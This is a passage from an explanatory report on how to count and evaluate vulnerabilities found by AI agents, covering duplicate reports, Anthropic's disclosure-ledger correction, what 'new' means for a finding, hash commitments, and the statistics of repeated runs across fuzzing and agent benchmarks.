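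These results come from one small program, and Klees and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds for others. But they cite a separate study by van Tonder and colleagues, which used patches to other programs and also found that both methods tend to overcount.

### Where "one patch, one bug" fails

The patch experiment assumes that each patch fixes exactly one bug and each bug has exactly one patch. But developers often fix several things in one change, as they did in the imported batch. If the researchers had not split that batch, their total would have been five bugs instead of nine. Klees and colleagues admit that another reader might have divided some changes differently, and they call the definition of a distinct bug "a subjective question with no easy answer".

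A patch can also stop a crash by accident, such as by rearranging memory so that a stray read lands on harmless data. Sanitizers catch many but not all of these cases. Four of the inputs stopped causing crashes after changes that the researchers couldn't connect with any bug, so they left those inputs unassigned.

One bug may also need several patches. Programmers copy code, and a check missing from the original will be missing from the copies too. Whether that counts as one bug or several is partly a matter of convention. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) audits a test of whether agents can reproduce known bugs. It found many official fixes that repaired a flaw on one path through the code but left it on another.

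Counting bugs by their fixes requires a patch, which is the method's biggest limitation for new findings. Klees and colleagues could look back over years of repairs, but most of the findings Anthropic has reported are still unpatched. For those, someone has to predict which ones the same fix would remove.

CVE records are not a reliable substitute for that judgment. At least four findings on Anthropic's dashboard have two CVE records each. One, in the operating system FreeBSD, has a title that lists a terminal-handling flaw and a memory-management flaw, so its two records probably stand for two bugs that Anthropic reported together. Another, in the encryption library wolfSSL, also has two records, but its title describes a single overflow. Either count, of findings or of CVE records, can therefore be higher than the other, even for the same work.

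### Grouping written reports

When an agent describes a bug only in prose, there is no stack trace to hash. File names and line numbers help match reports, but two reports of the same bug may give different locations. In the invented photo program, an agent may place the `load` bug in `load`, where the mistake is, or in `copy`, where the program fails.

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* uses each claim's file, line, title and description to retrieve possible matches from its reviewed list of bugs, and then judges the ambiguous ones. It also reviews the source code independently and requires someone to confirm the flaw by triggering it in an isolated environment. It distinguishes one bug from another with a "one-fix rule", which seems to apply the principle behind the cxxfilt experiment to fixes that may not exist yet.

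The researchers also used the procedure on 1,350 reports that the models had rejected on a second look. Independent review and confirmation left 88 reports in 84 groups. After checking these against the whole collection, the researchers added 27 findings to their confirmed list. Presumably many of the others matched bugs already on the list, in which case a group that had survived review and confirmation was still more likely than not to be a repeat.

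Other researchers have used language models to do the grouping. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) describes a bug-finding system built for a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which redundant submissions lowered a team's score. The system first compares the file and line where each crash occurred. Since one bug can crash on different lines, it also has three language models compare pairs of crash reports, and treats a pair as duplicates if at least two models classify it that way. This should reduce overcounting. However, different bugs that crash on the same line may still be counted as one, because the system apparently treats them as duplicates before any model compares them.

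*GPTrace* (Herter, 2025) turns stack traces and other information about a crash into embeddings, lists of numbers arranged so that similar texts get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups the crashes whose numbers are close. Herter reports that this works noticeably better than hand-written rules for comparing stack traces, and better than some more elaborate methods. The technique was designed for crashes. Embeddings could also be applied to prose reports, but similar wording doesn't imply a shared cause. A model that finds the same kind of mistake in two neighbouring functions will probably write two nearly identical reports, even though each function needs its own fix.

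*Beyond Automation* (2026) measures how much of this checking AI-assisted reports can require. It studied penetration testers, who try to break into systems with the owners' permission. Experts examined 411 candidate findings from testers who could use language models and 139 from testers who could not. They excluded 25.5% of the 411 (about 105), some because they lacked evidence and others because they were not independent of another finding, so fewer than 25.5% were duplicates.

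The testers with language models still produced 173% more accepted findings than the others. Together, the figures imply that experts excluded roughly a fifth of the unaided group's findings as well. Most of the experts' extra work therefore came from the larger number of findings, and only a little from a higher share of bad ones. The testers were people using AI for help, so an agent working alone might do better or worse.

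### Anthropic's correction of November 2026

The clearest public example of duplicates inflating an AI total comes from Anthropic. In the dashboard update of 2 November 2026, three totals were lower than a month earlier: findings reported to maintainers, findings maintainers had acknowledged, and findings Anthropic had sent to maintainers directly, without a check by an outside firm. Anthropic explained that it had stopped counting many reported findings because they duplicated its other findings. It had also removed some findings it had withdrawn.

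According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Launches Free AI Vulnerability Scanner for Open-Source Projects* (2026), on 2 October the dashboard showed just over 6,000 findings reported to maintainers. The November figure was 5,087, about 15% lower.

The correction may well have been larger than that, because any new reports sent during October would have partly hidden it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that the November version of Anthropic's ledger, the public list of its individual findings, had 1,654 duplicates among its 7,349 entries, or more than a fifth. The August version had only two entries labelled "merged", although EconoTimes cautions that the labels aren't directly comparable. Withdrawn findings rose much less over the same period, from 245 to 419.

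Most of the duplicates seem to have been among the reports that no outside firm had checked. When Anthropic announced OSS Scanner on 8 October, it said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for them in bulk, according to EconoTimes. The November dashboard lists 3,225 findings sent directly. If those figures cover the same kind of report, the total fell by around 1,700, or about a third. That is close to the number of duplicates in the ledger, so this explanation is plausible, though the match could be partly a coincidence.

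Anthropic's ledger labels a finding a duplicate when it is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, and bugs that were already known are handled separately. The 1,654 duplicates are therefore evidence about Anthropic's own counting, not about how often other people found the bugs first. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a security company that tracks Anthropic's findings, instead presents the duplicates as the result of delay, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that somebody else will find and fix the bug first. Delay can have that effect, but the ledger doesn't label those cases as duplicates.

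VulnCheck also questions how the true positive rate could rise to 94.2% while duplicates accumulated. Both can happen because Anthropic counts a duplicate as a true positive if the bug is real. The rate is useful for judging whether the reports are correct, but multiplying it by the number of reports doesn't give the number of different bugs.

It is also unclear how many duplicates remain among the candidates. The number of candidates rose from just over 29,000 in early October to 37,966 in November. Anthropic defines a candidate as a "distinct" crash or hypothesis but doesn't explain in its glossary how it tells them apart. Since so many duplicates reached the maintainers, there are probably many more among the candidates nobody has reviewed. The 37,966 candidates could represent far fewer different bugs, even if nearly every candidate describes a real one.

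Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the correction and for leaving the duplicates in the ledger, where outsiders could count them. An organisation that publishes only a running total might have just as many duplicates. The correction came late for maintainers, though, because they had already received the reports.

### Duplicates from different finders

Maintainers also receive reports of the same bug from people who have never been in contact. In April 2026 Stenberg wrote that almost every security report to curl involved AI to some degree. One sign, he wrote, was that curl was receiving very detailed duplicates, which he didn't think people could have written unaided. Such duplicates are to be expected when many people run similar models on the same public code. They are also slow to handle, because a maintainer may have to understand two long reports before noticing that one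 fix would resolve both.

Anthropic has seen the same trend as a finder of bugs. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), it says that a bug found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another, and that rediscovery is becoming more common. It gives this as a reason to shorten the time maintainers have before it publishes a vulnerability. From January 2027, the limit will fall from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws, and to 45 for the rest. Anthropic published no rediscovery rate, so the size of the increase is unknown.

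If two companies each find ten bugs and six are the same, both can truthfully claim ten. Adding their totals gives twenty, but together they have found only fourteen different bugs. Combined totals from different organisations can therefore overstate the number of bugs found, especially when the organisations have scanned the same popular projects.

The overlap between searches can also help estimate how many bugs a program contains, using a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one search finds 100 bugs and a second finds 80, including 40 of the first 100. If the second search found about the same share of all the bugs as it did of the first search's bugs, 40%, the program has about 200. This works only if the searches are independent. Two people who use similar models will tend to find the same easy bugs and miss the same hard ones, so the overlap will be large and the estimate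 too low. A maintainer who keeps receiving the same reports therefore can't conclude that few bugs are left.

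## Was the vulnerability unknown before?

A bug that someone finds may already have been found by someone else or made public. Announcements call findings "new", "novel" or "zero-day", often without saying who didn't know about the bug. ("Zero-day" usually means that developers don't know about a flaw and so have had zero days to fix it.) These words have at least five meanings, and each requires different evidence.

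| Meaning of "new" | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The maintainers didn't know about the bug | Their reply to the report, checked against earlier reports they had received |
| No public record described it | A search of CVE records, bug trackers, mailing lists and code changes |
| The current version still contained it | A proof-of-concept input that works on the latest code |
| The model hadn't read about it in training | A public trail that begins only after the model's training data ends |
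| It is a new kind of flaw | A comparison with earlier research by someone who knows the field well |

A finding can be new in some of these senses and old in others. Suppose a user describes a bug on a public forum and the maintainers never see the post. Two years later, an agent reports the same bug. The maintainers didn't know about it, and the latest version still contains it, but the forum post had already made it public and may have been in the model's training data.

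None of this evidence can show that nobody knew about the vulnerability before. An attacker who finds a useful flaw has good reason to keep it secret, so investigators can establish only that they found no sign of earlier knowledge.

### What public claims mean by "new"

Most claims seem to mean that the software's developers didn't know about the vulnerability. Palo Alto Networks' *Frontier AI vulnerability burst* advertises a system for "novel vulnerability discovery". The security company also writes about using AI to discover "unknown vulnerabilities", so "novel" probably describes the individual bugs, though a reader could easily take it to mean new kinds of flaw.

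Even a bug that its developers did not know about may never have put users at risk. ITPro's *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* describes a flaw that Google's AI bug finder discovered in the database engine SQLite in 2024. The developers fixed it on the day they received the report, before it appeared in an official release, so it never reached ordinary users.

The evidence is stronger for the flaw in FreeBSD's file server that Anthropic described in April 2026. FreeBSD (2026) reported in its own security advisory that it corrected version 13.5, a supported release, on 26 March. The flaw was therefore still present in software people were running, and the maintainers agreed that it needed a fix.

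Anthropic's true positive rate doesn't measure novelty, because it also counts bugs that someone had already reported. The patch count is better evidence, because Anthropic counts a bug as "patched upstream" only if the patch landed after the report was sent. Even then, someone else may have reported the bug first.

Whether a model had already read about a bug matters for judging the model, though users benefit equally from the fix either way. Prior exposure is the main worry with public test bugs, and it is hard to rule out for any flaw that people have discussed online. *Can AI do novel security research?* (Kettle, 2026) describes a way around this problem. James Kettle, research director at the security firm PortSwigger, had invented a way to detect when one web server alters a message before passing it to another. Because he had never published the technique, a model that proposed it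 couldn't be remembering it.

The best models available at the start of the project never proposed the technique when Kettle asked a general question. A more specific question raised the success rate to 5%. Kettle then added the older technique that had inspired him, and the rate fell to zero because the models focused on the wrong part of it. Newer models given the same hint reached 30%. This was a single technique, and Kettle knew which hint to give, so the figures are weak evidence of how often models invent things unprompted. But they show that a model can sometimes reach an answer it can't have read.

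### How a finding turns out not to be new

Often somebody else has already reported the bug. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* page tells reporters to treat any bug they found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". The first report may therefore reach the maintainers only hours before the others.

Many other reports to the kernel's security team describe bugs that its developers have already fixed. The page therefore requires reporters to name the exact version they tested and asks them to check that the bug is still present in recent code. TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* reported that Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complained in May 2026 of "enormous duplication" on the private security list. He said people were spending their time replying that a bug had been fixed a week or a month earlier. GamingOnLinux's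 *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026) quotes more of the same post, in which Torvalds calls AI-detected bugs "pretty much by definition not secret".

More than one firm may report a flaw before a patch appears. *51 posts tagged "ai-security-research"* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a timeline for two serious flaws in the programming language PHP. The security firm Wiz found the first with AI help on 19 August 2026 and reported both on 24 August. PHP's developers acknowledged the reports four weeks later and released patches on 21 October. Another firm, Calif, had also reported the flaws. Either firm could truthfully say that the flaws were unfixed when it reported them, but the timeline comes from Wiz and doesn't show which firm reported them first.

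Sometimes a vulnerability has already been patched by the time it is reported. After Anthropic updated its ledger in late August, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck counted 18 revealed findings that somebody had patched before Anthropic told the maintainers (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). The ledger then listed 202 fixed findings, so if all 18 were among them, about one in eleven had been patched before Anthropic reported it.

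The 18 cases don't show that the agent copied anyone. The agent may have found a bug while it was still open, and the maintainers may then have fixed it while the finding waited for triage. Or the agent may have searched an old version of the code when the bug was already gone from the current version. Garrity's total doesn't separate these possibilities. A few cases might also have wrong dates, since Anthropic now has a procedure for correcting patch dates that it published by mistake.

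Garrity (2026) had noticed the pattern in June. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* links to one example, which the dashboard now lists as a low-severity flaw in Temporal, a system for running automated workflows. Garrity also mentions an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. The figure of one in eleven may not hold for the rest of the ledger, because outsiders can check only the revealed findings, and a patch is one of the things that prompts Anthropic to reveal a finding.

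An agent can also find a bug because somebody else has hinted at it. Willison relays a report from Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language, that his website was receiving probes for a flaw within about ten minutes of developers sharing a patch for discussion. Madhavapeddy also reported that his own agents could find bugs from such slight hints. An agent with internet access might therefore report a "new" bug that it found by reading about someone else's unfinished fix. Carlini and colleagues used containers without internet access, which rules this out for anything posted after they copied the code.

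Variants of published flaws are harder to classify. An agent can search systematically for other places where programmers made the same mistake. Schneier (2026), in *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster*, quotes a description of models "looking at past fixes to find similar bugs that weren't addressed". A reader objected in the comments that this wasn't really finding anything new. The Mythos run on curl also used this method. According to the report extract that Stenberg published, the agent built its list of variants to hunt for from curl's own database of published vulnerabilities.

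A variant that needs its own fix is a separate bug, and users are exposed to it until someone finds it, so the objection goes too far if it is about the bug. It is stronger if it is about the agent, because the agent knew from the published flaw what to look for. Credit is also less clear when the earlier patch was incomplete, as Ding and Wu found many official fixes to be, and the agent found only the path that the patch missed.

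### How sealed reports work

A finder who keeps a report private may later need to show that it existed before somebody else published the same bug. Anthropic's ledger uses hash commitments for this. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always produces the same code, but changing a single character produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the code, or to write a second text with the same code.

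The process has five steps:

1. Anthropic puts the finding into a structured file. The file names the project, the exact version of the code, the location of the bug and the time of discovery. It also contains the description, the steps to reproduce the failure and the severity ratings so far. The proof-of-concept file is represented by a hash of its own.
2. Anthropic arranges the file in a fixed format, with the fields in alphabetical order and no spaces between them, because even a stray space would change the result.
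3. It runs the file through a standard hash function, SHA-3-512, and lists the resulting code in the ledger. Before the maintainers have the report, the public sees only this code and a "date committed".
4. Once Anthropic has sent the report, it adds the status, the severity ratings and the discovery date. It reveals the project and the type of bug when the disclosure period ends, and normally publishes the original file.
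5. A reader downloads the file, runs it through the same function and compares the result with the code in the ledger. If they match, the text hasn't changed since Anthropic computed the code.

To show that the text existed by a certain date, the reader also needs evidence that the hash was public by then. The "date committed" isn't enough, because Anthropic explains that this date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date it computed or first listed the hash.

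Anthropic had earlier promised more. In May 2026, it wrote that the hashes allowed a finding's existence and commitment date to "be proved without revealing its content". According to its *Disclosure ledger*, Anthropic published a hash "immediately as proof of possession" once an outside firm had validated the finding. But Garrity reports that the ledger launched on 22 May and had no update until late August.

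Independent copies of the ledger can fill the gap. Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, wrote to a public security mailing list on 23 May that Anthropic's ledger was up to 1,611 entries. His message confirms the count but doesn't include the codes, so settling a dispute over one finding would require a saved copy of the page. By the August update, the ledger had 2,736 entries. About 1,125 codes therefore seem to have become public at once, regardless of the dates listed for them.

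Suppose a rival publishes a bug on 1 July, and Anthropic later reveals a finding about the same bug with a commitment date of 10 June. A copy of the ledger saved before 1 July that contains the code shows that Anthropic had the finding first. If the code first appeared in the ledger in August, readers have to trust Anthropic's date.

Even a well-dated commitment doesn't show that the finding is valid, that nobody else knew about it, or that an agent rather than a person wrote the report. A false report can be sealed as easily as a true one, and a dishonest finder could seal hundreds of guesses and reveal only the good ones. Anthropic's rules limit this by forbidding the removal of hashes, so readers can count the withdrawn entries. But they can't tell why most of them were withdrawn, because an entry withdrawn before it was revealed shows only its hash and date. Some withdrawals are harmless.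 If Anthropic edits a sealed report, the new text needs a new hash, and the old entry is marked "withdrawn".

### Has AI found new kinds of flaw?

In May 2026, after about a year of AI-assisted reports to curl, Stenberg wrote that the tools found "the usual and established kind of errors". They found more of these errors than any earlier tool had, but he had not seen any of them report a new kind of vulnerability.

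Published records mostly fit this description. About two-thirds of the 95 or so CVE records on Anthropic's November dashboard are for familiar memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer. The only record labeled "other" is also for a buffer overflow. *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, by the security vendor Securin, reports that memory corruption accounts for 50.1% of the weaknesses in AI-discovered CVE records, compared with 18.4% for all records in 2026. Injection flaws, in which a program runs an attacker's data as commands, account for 4.2% and 23.0% respectively.

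These figures can't settle the question, though. People who write CVE records choose from existing categories, so they may file an original attack under an old one. The large share of memory errors may also reflect where researchers point their agents, since a sanitizer makes those errors easy to confirm.

Some findings combine old ideas in a new way. Radware's *When Machines Find What Humans Missed for Decades* discusses the HTTP/2 Bomb, an attack that Calif discovered with OpenAI's Codex. The attack links techniques about ten years old that human researchers had not connected. Radware, another security vendor, doesn't consider it a new category of flaw.

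The best counterexample to Stenberg's observation came in August from Kettle's project. His system read 138 technical specifications, generated 30,000 ideas for attacks that make web servers misread where one message ends and the next begins, and tested them on websites whose owners had authorised it. He chose this type of attack because he had researched it for four years and would recognise an old idea. That expertise was useful because, when he simply asked for "novel techniques only", the output was rarely novel. Much of it looked like his own published work, and some of the rest was obscure enough that a newcomer could have thought it was new.

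The system confirmed about 700 vulnerable targets. Most of its findings were new ways to carry out a known type of attack, but PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026) also claims "a genuinely new class of vulnerability", called Shared-Parser Confusion. Servers often use the same code to read requests and responses, so they may process a request using a rule meant for responses. The system identified this while explaining one of its findings, and sometimes suggested that any feature for handling responses might be vulnerable in the same way.

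Kettle then searched for earlier work. The closest match he found was Orange Tsai's research on the Apache web server, which partly overlapped but didn't extend the idea to other servers. So there is a good case that the general idea is new, although the judgement is Kettle's and his employer sells security tools. In an early outside review, PentesterLab (2026), a security training site, called the results good but considered the research method the bigger lesson.

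Kettle says that the AI system proposed Shared-Parser Confusion, that he validated it, and that neither would have discovered it alone. Hughes (2026), in *Can AI invent new attack techniques?*, PortSwigger's own summary, says the strongest results came when Kettle stepped back in to decide which leads to follow.

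## How often would the agent find the bug again?

Once a vulnerability has been verified, repeating the search adds no evidence that it is real, even if many runs missed it. Repeated runs do matter for a claim about ability, such as "This model can find flaws in the Linux kernel", because it is partly a prediction about the next attempt. One success shows only that the success rate is above zero, and the rate could be nine in ten or one in a thousand.

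An agent's results vary from run to run because its language model picks each word partly at random, and an early choice, such as which file to open first, affects everything that follows. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), a paper about security benchmarks for agents, argues that benchmarks usually report a single run or an average, which hides how much the runs differ.

### What fuzzing researchers learned by repeating runs

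In the experiments by Klees and colleagues, AFLFast's median number of crashes on the utility nm over 30 runs was nearly three times AFL's. But one run of AFL produced just over 1,200 crashes and one run of AFLFast produced about 800, so anyone who compared only those two runs would have concluded that AFL was better.

Making a fuzzer use the same sequence of random numbers every time isn't enough to make its runs repeatable, as Zhang, Malmain and colleagues found over hundreds of 23-hour runs in *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing*. On the database engine SQLite, with the random numbers fixed, the fastest run still tried about 14 times as many inputs as the slowest. The researchers traced one such case to a system call that occasionally failed. The failure slightly changed which code the program executed, so the fuzzer kept an input in some runs and discarded it in others. Since a fuzzer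 builds new inputs from the ones it has kept, the runs diverged within seconds.

These differences can change which fuzzer appears to be best. Zhang and colleagues collected nine experiments from spring 2021 that compared the same 11 fuzzers on the same 22 programs, usually with about 20 runs per fuzzer. Only one program produced the same ranking in all nine experiments. In one case, the second-best fuzzer came ninth in a repeat of the experiment on another day.

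### How to compare two sets of runs

The Mann–Whitney test compares each run of one tool with each run of another. Suppose tool A finds 3, 5, 8, 9 and 12 bugs in five runs, and tool B finds 2, 4, 6, 7 and 10. A's average is 28% higher, and A is ahead in 16 of the 25 pairs of runs. But two equally good tools would produce a split at least this uneven about 55% of the time, so these runs are hardly any evidence that A is better.

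The effect size is the share of pairs that A wins, here 64%. A share of 50% means no difference, and 100% means that A's worst run beat B's best.

The effect size determines how many runs a comparison needs. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for this, which in terms of the effect size *p* is roughly:

$$n \approx \frac{1.8}{(p - 0.5)^2}$$

For a 95% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold, each tool needs 12 runs if tool A wins 90% of the pairs of runs, 29 if it wins 75%, and 92 if it wins 64%. In the researchers' coverage data, 20 runs were enough for about 55% of the fuzzer pairs. For another 15%, even the hundred or more runs they had pooled were too few.

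Zhang and colleagues don't expect anyone to do thousands of runs. They suggest using a small pilot experiment to find programs on which the tools clearly differ, then concentrating the runs on those programs. This saves computing time, but it also biases the benchmark toward programs that show large differences, so the results may not apply to ordinary software.

### Runs that end without a result

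Some runs stop before the tool has found anything. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Directed Fuzzers*, studied fuzzers that aim at one known bug and are judged by how long they take to trigger it. They ran each of five fuzzers 160 times on each of 12 bugs, with a 24-hour limit per run. If a run reaches the limit, nobody knows how long it would have needed. Leaving out such runs makes the tool look better than it is, and recording them as 24 hours understates the time needed.

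Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, and they handle it with survival analysis. Kim and colleagues recommend the log-rank test, a standard method of survival analysis. Each time a run finds the bug, the test compares each tool's number of finds with the number expected from its share of the runs still searching. A run that times out counts as still searching until the time limit and then drops out, so it doesn't need an invented finishing time.

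The choice of statistical test can change the conclusion. The fuzzer DAFL took a median of about 12 minutes to find one bug and AFLGo about 18, but DAFL timed out in 17 of its 160 runs and AFLGo in only one. With the failures recorded as 24 hours, the Mann–Whitney test favoured DAFL (p = 0.014), but the log-rank test showed no significant difference (p > 0.5).

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tests' results to the false finishing times. That is probably not the main reason, because the Mann–Whitney test uses only ranks, and a run that never found the bug still ranks last when it is recorded as 24 hours. The log-rank test gives more weight to what happens late in the runs, where AFLGo did better. DAFL is the better choice when only 15 minutes are available, but AFLGo is better over a full day. A plot of all 160 times makes this easy to see, and Kim and colleagues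 recommend publishing one with the test.

Agents also stop when they run out of time or money. An agent that fails in two hours might have succeeded in three, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the budget for each run.

### Heelan's hundred runs

Sean Heelan, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), measured how often a model found one particular bug. Heelan had already found, by hand, a memory flaw in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He gave OpenAI's model o3 about 3,300 lines of code that included the flaw, told it which type of flaw to look for, and repeated the request 100 times. (The model had no tools, so by this report's definition it wasn't an agent.)

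The model found the flaw in 8 of the 100 runs. Heelan writes that it reported no bug in another 66 and that "the remaining 28 reports" were false alarms. These figures add up to 102, and Heelan doesn't explain why. The 28 counts reports rather than runs, so some runs may have produced more than one report, or one of the numbers may be wrong. The discrepancy makes little difference to the calculations below.

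Eight hits in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%. This range is the 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty. It contains every true rate for which eight hits would be within about two standard deviations of the expected number. At a true rate of 4%, 100 runs would produce four hits on average, and eight would be about the most that luck could plausibly explain. Shorter tests leave far more uncertainty. AISLE used three runs in its tests of small models, and even three successes in three runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 44%.

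Heelan also tried two older Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it. Heelan describes o3's result as a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7. That may be right, but two equally good models would produce a gap as wide as 8 to 3 about one time in five. The gap of 8 to 0 between o3 and Sonnet 3.5 is much harder to attribute to chance.

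A low rate can still be useful if runs are cheap. At a rate of 8%, each run has a 92% chance of missing the flaw, so the chance that *n* independent runs all miss it is 0.92ⁿ. This falls below 5% at 36 runs. A 95% chance of finding the flaw at least once therefore requires 36 runs, or anywhere from 19 to about 72 given the uncertainty in the rate.

Those 36 runs would also produce about ten false alarms and about three correct reports. In a real search, nobody knows in advance which reports are correct, so a person has to check all thirteen. In a reply to a reader, Heelan argued that with some way to verify the reports "it doesn't matter if the LLM generates 99% nonsense". That is true when a sanitizer can check them. When an expert has to, checking the false alarms may cost more than the runs.

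Heelan then made the task harder by supplying about 12,000 lines of code, enough to cover all the commands that ksmbd handles. o3 found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. At that rate, it would take 299 runs to have a 95% chance of finding the flaw at least once. While reading the output, Heelan noticed that o3 had also reported a similar flaw he hadn't known about, in the code that logs a user off. This flaw was real, and it received a CVE record and a fix.

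That one report was enough to establish the new vulnerability, but it is very weak evidence of how often o3 would find such a flaw, and Heelan gives no rate for it. He estimates the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50. He also knew the code well because he had just found a closely related bug in it. A reader without that knowledge might have dismissed the correct report along with the incorrect ones.

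### Two attempts at every task

Heelan's experiment covers one known bug and a model from 2025. *MobileCybench*, from September 2026, covers much more but has fewer repetitions. It gave five agents 13 Android applications to attack in up to four settings each, which makes 250 combinations of agent and task. Each agent had two attempts at each task, with two hours per attempt. An attempt succeeded if it triggered at least one of the benchmark's probes, which are automated checks for broken security properties.

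The agents succeeded at least once in 77 of the 250 combinations. Both attempts succeeded in 47 of these, and only one did in the other 30. The benchmark's overall success rate is 30.8% if either attempt may count, but 24.8% per attempt. Both figures are correct, but an announcement that counts the best of two or more attempts needs to say so, because extra attempts can only raise the score.

If every combination had the same 24.8% chance of success, about 15 would have succeeded on both attempts. In fact, 47 did, so the agents solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. On wallabag, an app for saving web articles, 19 of the 20 combinations that succeeded at least once succeeded both times. On Nextcloud Talk, a messaging app, only one of eight did. An average over all the tasks would be a poor guide to the results on either app.

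When both attempts succeeded and the researchers could identify the vulnerability each time, the agent found the same one in 42 of 44 cases. Some of the inconsistency between attempts had nothing to do with skill, because in a few cases the model's provider blocked one attempt under its abuse policy.

| Agent's model | Both attempts | One attempt | Total, out of 50 | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
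| GPT-5.6-Sol | 10 | 9 | 19 (38%) | 26–52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12 | 6 | 18 (36%) | 24–50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 | 6 | 16 (32%) | 21–46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 5 | 14 (28%) | 17–42% |
| GLM-5.2 | 6 | 4 | 10 (20%) | 11–33% |

These results are not enough to choose between GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.5. The intervals of all five agents overlap, and the order at the top depends on the scoring. GPT-5.6-Sol leads when success in either attempt is enough, but GPT-5.5 has more successes when each attempt is counted separately, 30 to 29.

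But overlapping intervals don't prove that the agents are equal. Because all five attempted the same tasks, a more sensitive method is to compare two agents only on the tasks where their results differed. GPT-5.6-Sol and GLM-5.2 differed on nine tasks, and GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded on all nine. If the two were equally likely to succeed, a result this one-sided would occur about 0.4% of the time. Of the ten pairs of agents, this is the only one whose difference remains significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

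The choice of applications adds more uncertainty than the number of attempts. Each application appears in up to 20 of the 250 combinations, so the combinations aren't independent. If they were, the interval for the overall rate would be roughly 25% to 37%. To account for this, the researchers drew new sets of 13 applications at random from the original 13, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the rate for each set. This gave an interval of about 17% to 47%. A third attempt at the same tasks would hardly narrow it, because there would still be only 13 applications.

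### Do repeated scans find the same bugs?

Several other studies have repeated their runs, with similar results. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested whether agents could reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. The same agent reproduced 56 in its first run and 52 in its second. The totals were close, but it reproduced 11 flaws only in the first run and 7 only in the second, for a combined total of 63. A third attempt at the failures added one more, and further attempts added none.

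Open-ended searches vary more. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* reports that three identical runs on one application produced 3, 6 and 11 different findings. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results across three rounds, though Google's Gemini came close. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* ran every model twice, and one of its comparisons reversed. A change in the setup appeared to reduce GPT-5.5's findings by 17 in one run and increase them by five in the other.

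Three more studies did five or ten identical runs. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) scanned the image library Pillow ten times with a system developed at IBM. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) searched the firmware of Caliptra, a security component for data-centre chips, five times. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from the security vendor Snyk, ran each scan of JavaScript code five times and compared the models' reports with those of Snyk's own scanner. For this last study, the table includes only the models' reports that the scanner had not also made.

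| Study | Identical runs | Different results in total | In every run | In only one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Patch-to-PoC* | 2 | 63 | 45 (71%) | 18 (29%) |
| *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (model GLM-5.3) | 2 | 160 | 82 (51%) | 78 (49%) |
| MacDonald and colleagues | 5 | 25 | 3 (12%) | 16 (64%) |
| *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (extra reports) | 5 | 161 | 14% | 80 (50%) |
| Wu and colleagues | 10 | 243 | 56 (23%) | 55 (23%) |

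The rows aren't directly comparable, because a finding is less likely to appear in every run when there are more runs. The matching can also exaggerate the differences between runs. Snyk treats two reports as the same only if they give the same line of code, and a model may well report the same bug on different lines.

A finding that appears only once could still be a real bug. In Snyk's figures, 85% of the reports that matched its own scanner appeared in all five runs, compared with 14% of the reports that didn't match. This seems to suggest that one-off findings are false alarms, but the scanner isn't ground truth and may have missed real bugs.

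MacDonald and colleagues provide better evidence, because maintainers reviewed their findings without knowing which tool had produced them. Three of the five scans left 24 findings, and all 24 counted as real after the researchers settled disagreements over six of them. The 24 findings described 16 different issues, so at least eight issues must have appeared in only one of the three scans, and a single scan could easily have missed them.

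Repeating a scan is therefore a reasonable way to find more bugs, up to a point. Each of the ten scans by Wu and colleagues reported 125 to 147 findings, on average a little over half of the 243 found across all ten. The second scan added about 32 new findings and the third about 18. From the overlap, the researchers estimate that their system would eventually report about 302. They hadn't confirmed these findings as vulnerabilities, so the figures describe the tool's consistency, not the number of flaws in Pillow. Each scan with a small model cost about $161. Ten of them together reproduced at least 97% of what each of three more powerful models had reported in a single scan. Two of those single scans cost nearly $900 each.

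Repeating a scan can't find a bug that the system never examines. Wu and colleagues had deliberately used an old version of Pillow, in which people later found and fixed 21 vulnerabilities. The system's first stage selects suspicious places in the code by fixed rules. It passed only five of the 21 to the language model, so more scans would not have found the other 16. A typical scan reported one of the five, and ten scans together reported four.

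## What do tests on known bugs measure?

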